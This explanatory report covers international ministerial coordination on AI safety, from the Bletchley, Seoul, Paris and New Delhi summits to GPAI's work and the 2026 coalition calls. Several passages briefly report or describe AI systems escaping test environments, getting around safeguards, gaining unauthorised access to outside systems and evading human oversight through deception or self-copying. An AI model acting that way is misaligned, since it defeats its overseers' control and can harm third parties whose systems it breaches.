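# Ministerial coordination on AI safety and security: the AI summits, the Global Partnership on AI, and what their agreements commit governments to

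## The meetings and the texts they produce

Ministerial coordination on AI safety and security is the attempt by national governments to agree, at meetings of ministers and heads of government, how to handle the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a standing body whose own ministerial meetings began before the summits. In *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, the OECD, the Paris-based economic organisation that provides GPAI's secretariat, puts its membership at 46 countries and the European Union. In autumn 2026, two smaller groups of governments produced texts outside the summits and GPAI, and AI companies co-signed one of them.

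The meetings mostly produce written declarations, statements, summaries and calls to action. How far a text commits anyone depends first on who agreed to it and in what capacity.

### Why governments coordinate

Nearly all countries use frontier models that only a few countries build. On the last day of the Bletchley summit, a group of leaders met the heads of ten AI companies to discuss safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the companies. Eight are American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent, and Mistral AI is French. No Chinese company took part. China has strong developers, but including them would still leave only a handful of countries that build frontier models. Leaders of ten countries attended the session, and seven of those countries had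 no company taking part.

A government can set conditions for selling a model in its territory, but it generally cannot make a foreign company test a model before using it internally, protect it from theft, or report an accident in the company's laboratory. Strict rules in one country may also push developers and investors towards another, so each government has a reason to want the others to adopt similar rules.

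Governments have given much the same reasons. According to the UK Government (2023), the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, accepted that they needed to work together on the largest risks. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reports that signatories of the Paris Call, a joint text of governments and companies from November 2026, wrote that neither states nor companies could manage the risks alone.

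In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for oversight of frontier models. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that its 22 endorsers cited incidents in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It adds that they wanted countries in every region to have trusted ways to evaluate models, so that the gap between countries would not widen. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (OECD, 2026) also links a sharper debate about AI risk to agents escaping their test environments.

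### Safety and security

AI safety deals with unintended harm from accidents, harmful behaviour by the system itself, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. AI security deals with deliberate harm by people. They may misuse a model to mount a cyberattack or design a weapon, tamper with the model, or steal its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and are enough to run the model elsewhere. Some events involve both, as when an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, which is a safety failure for its developer and a security breach for the other company.

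Forums use "safety" and "security" loosely. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers put "AI safety" in the title of their statement, but the severe risks they agreed to work on included AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This is misuse, which is strictly a security matter. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that evaluators under the Paris Call are to examine malicious use in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical matters, as well as loss of control.

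Translation can further blur the distinction between safety and security. Spanish uses *seguridad* for both, and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color uses that word in the title of the Call, while Sabah, in Turkish, uses two separate words. The risks a text covers are a better guide to its scope than the noun in its title. The summits have not always emphasized either word. The guiding pillars of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 were people, planet and progress (OECD, 2026).

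### Who meets, and what they can promise

Governments send four kinds of people to these meetings. Leaders (presidents and prime ministers) can commit a whole government politically and settle disputes between its ministries. Ministers speak for a department, in this field usually digital affairs, technology or industry. Officials negotiate the drafts beforehand and oversee the work programme afterwards. Experts often come from universities and companies. They test, measure and advise, but cannot commit a government to anything.

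At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, the ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The leaders' declaration ranks higher but had fewer countries behind it. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia are listed only in the ministers' statement.

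Much of the work happens below ministerial level. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes an ordinary working meeting, held at the OECD in Paris over three days in November 2025. Government representatives reviewed GPAI's projects for the year and discussed the plan for 2026, and there were workshops for experts alongside.

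Governments are invited to these meetings at ministerial level, but some send other representatives. The declaration from GPAI's Belgrade meeting (GPAI, 2024) opens in the name of "the ministers and representatives". Serbia sent its minister for science and technology, the Slovak Republic sent a state secretary, and five delegations took part by video link.

In most countries, a minister can promise what the ministry already has the power and money to do, such as lend experts, publish guidance, join a project or support a text. Anything that touches another ministry's field, such as defence or policing, normally needs cabinet approval. New spending and new legal duties for companies normally need parliament's approval. Treaties often do too, and in the United States two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify one. Cautious wording in a ministerial text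 may therefore reflect either reluctance or the limits of the ministers' authority.

According to the summary record of the December 2024 meeting in Belgrade (GPAI, 2025), every delegation supported the draft declaration, but one asked for more time to complete its internal approvals. The chair, Serbia's minister Jelena Begović, said the declaration would count as adopted once all delegations had finished their procedures. The published text is dated 4 December 2024, the day of the meeting, although at least one government had not yet completed its approvals.

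### Kinds of text

A declaration is a joint statement of what a group of governments believes and intends. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the first in the summit series. A ministerial statement is similar but is made in the ministers' own name. GPAI adopts its declarations by consensus, which means that no member objects. Members may still differ in how strongly they support a declaration.

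A chairs' summary carries much less weight than an agreed declaration, because the chairs write it on their own authority and the other participants need not adopt it. The Bletchley summit produced both kinds of text within two days. The attending countries agreed the declaration on 1 November, and the UK Government issued the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) on 2 November "in their capacity as Chair". When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, the published outcome was a summary from the two co-chairs, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea. That summary (GPAI, 2026) reports what ministers welcomed and underlined, which is good evidence of what the chairs heard but weak evidence of what any one minister would have signed.

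A recommendation is formal advice that an international organisation gives its members under its own rules. It is not legally binding, though the organisation may follow up on how members respond. A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to bind themselves under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. That intention, not the text's title, determines whether it is a treaty.

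This report uses "coalition text" for the calls of 2026, which a smaller group of willing governments signs, sometimes with companies, and leaves open for others to join. Attending a meeting is not the same as signing its text. ABC Color lists the leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary among the participants in the Paris meeting of 9 November 2026. None of those four countries is on the list of signatories that Sabah took from the Canadian prime minister's office a day later.

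The titles of these texts do not reliably show what kind of document they are. The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which is effectively a summit declaration despite its title. An opening note limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, so the series does not cover military AI.

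### The OECD and its AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. It compares their policies, collects data and sets standards that are mostly voluntary. In May 2019 its members adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles drawn from it.

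The Recommendation has two halves. Five principles address whoever builds or operates AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The other half is five recommendations to governments: invest in research, foster the data and computing that AI depends on, set policies that allow trustworthy AI to develop, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

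The fourth principle matters most for frontier AI. Under the 2019 version, systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. When members revised the Principles in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This comes close to what specialists mean by keeping control. The principle still contains no test, threshold or deadline, as one would expect of a text meant to cover everything from credit scoring to chatbots.

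Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the Recommendation, and any country that wants to join GPAI must do so. GPAI's texts therefore repeatedly refer to it, while the summits began with a narrower concern about the most capable models.

### The main meetings, 2020 to 2026

GPAI's ministers issued one declaration before Bletchley and three more by the end of 2024, according to the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*. Governments also address AI at meetings with a wider agenda. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists texts from the G20 and the G7, a group of seven large democracies with advanced economies.

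| Date | Meeting or launch | Convenor | Level | Text produced | Kind of text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Launch of GPAI | 15 founding members | Governments | None in the later series | Start of a standing body | OECD |
| November 2022 | GPAI, Tokyo | Japan | Ministers | GPAI Declaration | Ministerial declaration | OECD |
| October 2023 | G7 | Japan | Leaders | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Voluntary code for developers | ITU |
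| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Leaders and ministers | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration, with separate chair's texts | UK Government |
| December 2023 | GPAI, New Delhi | India | Ministers | GPAI Declaration | Ministerial declaration | OECD |
| 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, first day | South Korea and United Kingdom | Leaders | Seoul Declaration and annex | Summit declaration | Australian Government |
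| 22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, second day | South Korea and United Kingdom | Ministers | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministerial statement | AI Seoul Summit |
| 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI, New Delhi | India | Ministers | GPAI Declaration | Ministerial declaration | OECD |
| November 2024 | G20, Rio de Janeiro | Brazil | Leaders | Leaders' Declaration | Declaration on many subjects, AI among them | ITU |
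| 3–4 December 2024 | GPAI, Belgrade | Serbia, with the Slovak Republic | Ministers | Belgrade Declaration | Ministerial declaration | GPAI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France and India | Leaders | Paris statement | Summit declaration | AI Action Summit |
| June 2025 | G7 | Canada | Leaders | Statement on AI for Prosperity | Leaders' statement | ITU |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | Leaders and ministers | New Delhi summit declaration | Summit declaration | OECD |
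| 20 February 2026 | GPAI, New Delhi | Singapore and South Korea, with India as host | Ministers | Co-chairs' summary | Chairs' summary | GPAI |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | Leaders | The Call | Coalition text | Hindustan Times |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris meeting on AI safety and security | France | Leaders, with companies and civil society | Paris Call | Coalition text | ABC Color |

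Ministers most likely adopted no GPAI declaration in 2025. Slovakia told its EU partners in the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025) that it planned a ministerial summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November, where ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration". But the OECD's list ends with the Belgrade text, which GPAI's co-chairs still named in February 2026 as the guide to the body's work.

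The United Nations has a separate track, and scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026, alongside the yearly AI for Good summit. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), written beforehand, urged governments not to let the Dialogue become just two days of scripted national statements.

### Names that mislead

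In the Slovak note to the Council of the European Union, GPAI stands for the Global Partnership on AI, but in writing about EU law it often stands for general-purpose AI, the class of models that the EU's AI Act regulates under that name. "GPAI obligations" could therefore mean companies' legal duties or, less probably, the duties of the partnership's members. It is safest to use the abbreviation only for the partnership and to spell out "general-purpose AI".

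Some texts also share a city, so "the New Delhi Declaration" can mean GPAI's text of December 2023, GPAI's text of July 2024, or the summit declaration of February 2026. The OECD uses the phrase without a date for the July 2024 text, in which GPAI's members cite their December 2023 declaration (GPAI, 2024). Both the body and the date are needed to identify the document.

"Paris" can also refer to more than one text or meeting. The Paris statement of February 2025 came from a summit that drew more than 90 countries, according to the Australian Government page *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), whereas the Paris Call of November 2026 began with six governments. GPAI's ministers also met in Paris, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, which gives no date for the meeting. Emmanuel Macron, Justin Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general,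 Mathias Cormann, presented its conclusions. All three appear together in the Australian Government's photograph of the February 2025 summit, so the GPAI meeting probably took place alongside it.

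## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no secretariat, so each host government organises its meeting, drafts the declaration and largely decides the declaration's subject. Governments negotiate the draft in private, but the European Union, which needs its member states' approval before it can endorse a declaration, has internal papers that show how the Paris and New Delhi declarations developed.

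### How a declaration is made

Summit hosts start work many months ahead. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, which France chaired with India, a working group on AI governance met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, gives its membership as 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group looked for points of consensus and tried to map the fields that AI governance covers.

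Officials then negotiate the declaration. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates of the Paris negotiations. In November 2024 the European Commission told member states that it meant to endorse the summit's non-binding statements, and on 2 December they authorised it to negotiate. Their officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent written comments. They received the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The member states then voted in writing, and by the evening of 6 February all had voted in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025).

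The wording was therefore almost settled when leaders arrived, though one sentence did change late. In the AI Action Summit text that circulated on 7 February, participants claimed to have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance. In the adopted version, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, they only take note of discussions in international forums where governments examine the subject. The mapping had been a main task of the working group, so at least one government was probably unwilling to endorse the result. Singh and Verdier described the group's work in a separate statement.

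The New Delhi text was settled even earlier. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU officials had a revised draft on 10 February 2026. The copy attached to the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated 13 February, differs from the published declaration only in minor wording corrections and in blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. India never filled in the number, and the final preamble refers to participants "from countries and international organizations".

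Governments then decide whether to endorse the declaration by letting the host add their names to a list. They can do so late, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. In New Delhi, observers expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it appeared late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The wording had barely changed in ten days, so the delay probably had more to do with who would endorse the text than with its content.

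Summit hosts are not obliged to continue the previous host's agenda. At Seoul, leaders wrote that they were building on Bletchley, and the Paris signatories commended both earlier summits, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention any previous summit.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration has the broadest description of extreme risk in the series. In it, 28 countries and the EU wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They were also concerned about control, because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

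Besides the United States and China, the endorsers included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Russia was not among the countries represented.

The verbs show how far the governments meant to go. In diplomatic drafting, "recognise" and "affirm" record a belief, "note" acknowledges that something exists without approving it, and "resolve" and "commit" announce an intention to act. The Bletchley governments used "resolve" four times, to say that they would work together on AI through existing forums, intensify and sustain cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research on frontier safety, and keep up a global dialogue. "Commit" does not appear in the declaration, although the UK Government later wrote that New Zealand had "joined the commitment".

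The parts that come closest to regulation are qualified. The governments would identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act" on them. Each would build its own risk-based policies, which might differ with national circumstances and laws. The governments said developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities, but did not say they would require this openness.

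The Bletchley Declaration covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Its first two paragraphs describe what AI could do for health, education, science and the climate, and it later calls for help so that developing countries can build their own AI capacity. These themes dominated later summits.

### Seoul, May 2024

The leaders' declaration and the ministerial statement from Seoul treat risk very differently. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They mentioned a "broad range of risks" but did not describe any severe one. They recognised the particular responsibility of organisations that develop frontier AI and noted safety commitments that companies had made at the summit. In an annex, they stated a shared ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

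The Seoul ministers' statement has a long section on severe risk. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse the Seoul statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China's missing signature drew the most notice because its representatives attended the summit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* describes China as taking part in the safety discussions in person and looks forward to more engagement, but does not explain why China didn't sign. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China attended the ministerial meetings without joining the agreement.

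Ministers divided their statement into safety, innovation and inclusivity, and used their firmest language on innovation and inclusivity, where it would require the least of them. They wrote "we are committed" four times, always on those two subjects: supporting an environment for innovation, widening access to AI resources, promoting AI education, and advancing AI technologies that might help with problems such as climate change. In the safety section they "recognize", "affirm", "plan" and "aim". They use "resolve" once, about future scientific reports on AI risk.

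### The plan for severe-risk thresholds

The most specific thing ministers agreed to at Seoul was a plan to identify thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk without adequate precautions. The Australian Government reproduces the passages on thresholds, which appear throughout the safety section and again at the end of the statement.

Ministers first said that governments have a role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their own jurisdictions, and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed there. The first role does not cover a system that a developer uses only inside the company. Ministers then acknowledged a role, shared with companies, civil society, academia and the international community, in identifying thresholds.

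The ministers then described two kinds of capability that could pose a severe risk. One is meaningfully helping non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, which a model might do by getting around its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. For this second kind, ministers included a model's "propensity" as well as its capability, so its tendency to evade oversight would count along with its ability to do so. An assessment might also consider foreseeable misuse, how well the safeguards withstand attack, where and how people deploy the model, and how many people it reaches.

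Near the end, ministers set out a plan to work with the private sector, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which was then about nine months away.

Ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds by February 2025, but they did not promise to set any. They did not name an office to write the proposals or a body to decide on them, and they did not agree on what would happen to a model that crossed a threshold.

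Public accounts made the plan sound firmer than what the ministers had written. In its press release, the UK Government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. Its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said governments would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The Computer Weekly headline *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* went further, since a red line is normally a limit that nobody may cross, and the ministers had not written about any such limit.

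The proposals did not appear in the Paris statement, which contains no thresholds, even in draft, and does not mention the plan. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had agreed to the plan, 21 are on Canada's published list of Paris signatories. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but said nothing else about the two summits. The New Delhi declaration a year later does not mention thresholds either, though officials may have worked on proposals in private.

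A likely reason is that nobody was responsible for the task. The summits had no staff to carry work from one host to the next. The UK, which had co-chaired Seoul and promoted the plan hardest, changed government in July 2024, and the United States did so three weeks before the Paris summit. France had chosen a wider agenda for that summit. Missing the deadline also had no consequences, because the ministers had only expressed an ambition to meet it.

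### Paris, February 2025

France planned a broader summit from the start. The Council of the EU's note lists five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety fell mainly under trust in AI.

The statement follows that plan. Its signatories set out six priorities, among them closing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, making AI environmentally sustainable and helping labour markets adapt. They announced a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and recognised a need for more knowledge about AI's effects on jobs. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and wrote that its benefits depended on advancing trust and safety, but they described no severe risk. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's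 risks to "information integrity", broadly the reliability of the information people receive.

The clearest commitment in the Paris text concerns the United Nations. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already agreed in outline. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and that the panel presented its first report there. Both came about mostly through the UN process, which would have gone ahead without the Paris text.

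Canada's list has 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61, so one may have joined afterwards. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom attended and refused to sign.

The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The best available guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, published in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that restricting development would unfairly benefit established companies. He did not reject international rules outright, but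 wanted a regime that fosters AI "rather than strangles it". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) mentions reports that US officials objected to wording such as "sustainable and inclusive AI", a phrase close to the statement's title. It also quotes Vance's warning about authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and propaganda, which suggests that China's participation may have bothered him too.

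Explaining the UK's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the US. The UK signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the declaration's environmental language is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

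British reactions to the government's refusal were divided. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal risked the credibility the UK had earned by hosting the Bletchley summit. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal and mentioned the chance to keep working closely with US partners. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy, since the government still planned legal limits for the most powerful systems.

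The UK said it wanted more substance on security and governance, while the Trump administration said it wanted less regulation. France could not have satisfied both stated positions simply by making the statement stronger or weaker.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India organised its declaration around seven pillars, which it called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, human capital, and energy-efficient systems. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists as endorsers 87 countries, the EU, and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

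A wide range of governments endorsed the declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom came back, China stayed, and Russia joined. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the same text, as did Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list. South Africa, which had signed in Paris, is also missing. Some of these countries may have endorsed the declaration since. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on the evening of 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government portal, gives 91.

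These governments agreed to very little. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear anywhere in the declaration. The closest it comes is the pillar on secure and trusted AI, in which participants recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", of technical solutions, and of policy frameworks that enable innovation. They add that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can use or adapt.

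The most common operative phrases are "take note" and "we recognize", each used six times. Participants take note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects, a network of scientific institutions, a platform for social empowerment, principles for retraining workers, and a handbook on infrastructure. "Voluntary" appears ten times and "committed" once, in the last sentence, where participants "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

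The New Delhi declaration differs from the Paris statement in ways that help to explain why the United States could endorse it. It does not use the words "sustainable" or "inclusive", and its passage on security favours industry and innovation. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its government's position in 2025, when it refused the Paris statement on the grounds that it was too vague on governance and too thin on national security. The New Delhi declaration has less on governance and nothing on national security. The government may have seen no harm in a text that made so few claims. It may also have found the declaration easier to endorse once the United States supported it, which would mean that the US position mattered more to its decision in Paris than it admitted.

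Safety did come up in New Delhi, outside the declaration. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session on 20 February with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD, Mathias Cormann. Cormann said that governments and companies should occasionally slow down or even pause to test and monitor systems. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, compared the work to setting safe distances between aircraft, where regulators had to test the turbulence behind the A380 extensively before they could settle on a rule. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted development slowed until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. GPAI's ministers also met in New Delhi that day. Officials had settled the declaration's wording a week earlier, and none of these discussions changed it.

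### Did the series move from safety to adoption?

The table compares the five texts on the points most relevant to whether the summits moved from safety towards AI adoption and economic development.

| Text | Endorsed by | Severe risks described | Firmest wording on safety | Place of adoption and development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | Catastrophic harm, through misuse or problems of control | "Resolve" to cooperate and support research | Opening paragraphs and a passage on developing countries | UK Government |
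| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | "Support" for safety institutes and research | Innovation and inclusivity on a level with safety | Australian Government |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | "Plan" to identify thresholds; "resolve" to advance scientific reports | Two of three themes, with every use of "committed" | Australian Government |
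| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | "Will keep addressing" risks to information integrity | Most of the text | Prime Minister of Canada |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency | None | "Recognize the importance of security" | Six of seven pillars | Embassy of India, Belgrade |

The texts largely support the claim. Severe risk is central to the Bletchley declaration and detailed in the Seoul ministers' statement, but later texts omit it. The firmest verb used about safety weakens from "resolve" to "recognize".

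The change was less sudden than Vance's remark about the conference's old title implies. At Seoul, nine months before Paris, South Korea and the UK had already given innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. That summit also produced the most precise description of severe risks of any in the series, so one text could evidently cover a wider agenda and still treat extreme risk seriously. The passages on severe risk disappeared between May 2024 and February 2025, a period in which the host, the British and American governments, and the purpose of the meeting all changed.

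Declarations are also an imperfect record of what governments think, because they show only what every endorser would accept on a particular day. One large country's objection can remove a sentence that dozens of others would have kept. The New Delhi text is good evidence that 87 countries could not agree on language about extreme risk, or did not try to, but they may still have been worried about it.

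### The hosts' case for a wider agenda

Hosts have defended the change by pointing to wider participation. India's state broadcaster, News On AIR, described the New Delhi endorsements as a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for economic growth and social good. The Paris signatories stressed an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" and the urgent need to help developing countries build their own capacity. On this view, the government of a country without major AI companies or computing power has little to gain from a summit about catastrophic risks from a few companies' models, but has a reason to join one that covers skills, infrastructure and access.

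The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and at least 87 in New Delhi. Separate evidence of governments' priorities comes from the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN gathered before its Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The French and Indian agendas were therefore closer to what other governments said they wanted than a narrow safety agenda would have been.

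That does not show that the wider agenda brought countries in. A host also decides whom to invite, and a bigger meeting will usually gather more signatures whatever its subject. China, Brazil, India and the three African countries present had signed at Bletchley despite the declaration's language on severe risks. In Paris, CSIS judged that the larger agenda made consensus much harder to reach, although it suited France's aim of attracting investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Two of the governments that matter most to frontier AI did not sign the Paris declaration. They did sign in New Delhi, where the agenda was just as wide but the commitments were weaker. The softer wording probably did at least as much as the choice of topics to bring in the last and most difficult signatories.

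Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on what a summit is for. More governments now take part in the discussion, including many that will be affected by models built elsewhere. But the series has lost the only text in which ministers described specific dangerous capabilities and set themselves a deadline to act on them.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced on 28 January 2026 that preparations, made in close collaboration with India, were complete and funding was secure. The final decision was to follow in Delhi. At the New Delhi summit, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed Geneva as the venue. The United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

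The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate to coordinate preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". It estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

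The host's aims again include the word "safe", with the same weight as prosperity. The Swiss government has said it wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit. Its August announcement does not mention a declaration, severe risks or the thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul.

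## How GPAI works and how it differs from a summit

Unlike the summits, GPAI has fixed members, a permanent secretariat and a work programme that continues between ministers' meetings. But it gets less attention from presidents and prime ministers, and China is not a member.

### Origins

Canada and France initiated GPAI, according to the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024). Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. The fourteen were the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea.

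The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes how experts from government, industry, universities and civil society originally worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the groups, and one in Tokyo joined later. None of the groups dealt specifically with the most capable models, which ministers took up at Bletchley three years after GPAI's launch.

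The OECD housed GPAI's secretariat in Paris, but GPAI was a separate body with its own ministerial council. The OECD ran its own working party of governments on AI and its own network of experts.

### Why GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work

By the end of 2023 GPAI was at risk of losing its secretariat. The OECD hosted it under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to expire that December. *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat*, a concept note from GPAI (2024), records that members had tried and failed to negotiate a new memorandum during the year. They extended the old arrangement by six months while a working group, which initially had 18 members, looked for a lasting solution. The group proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and finding a secretariat outside the OECD, or merging GPAI with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. Members' representatives chose the merger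 on 7 March 2024.

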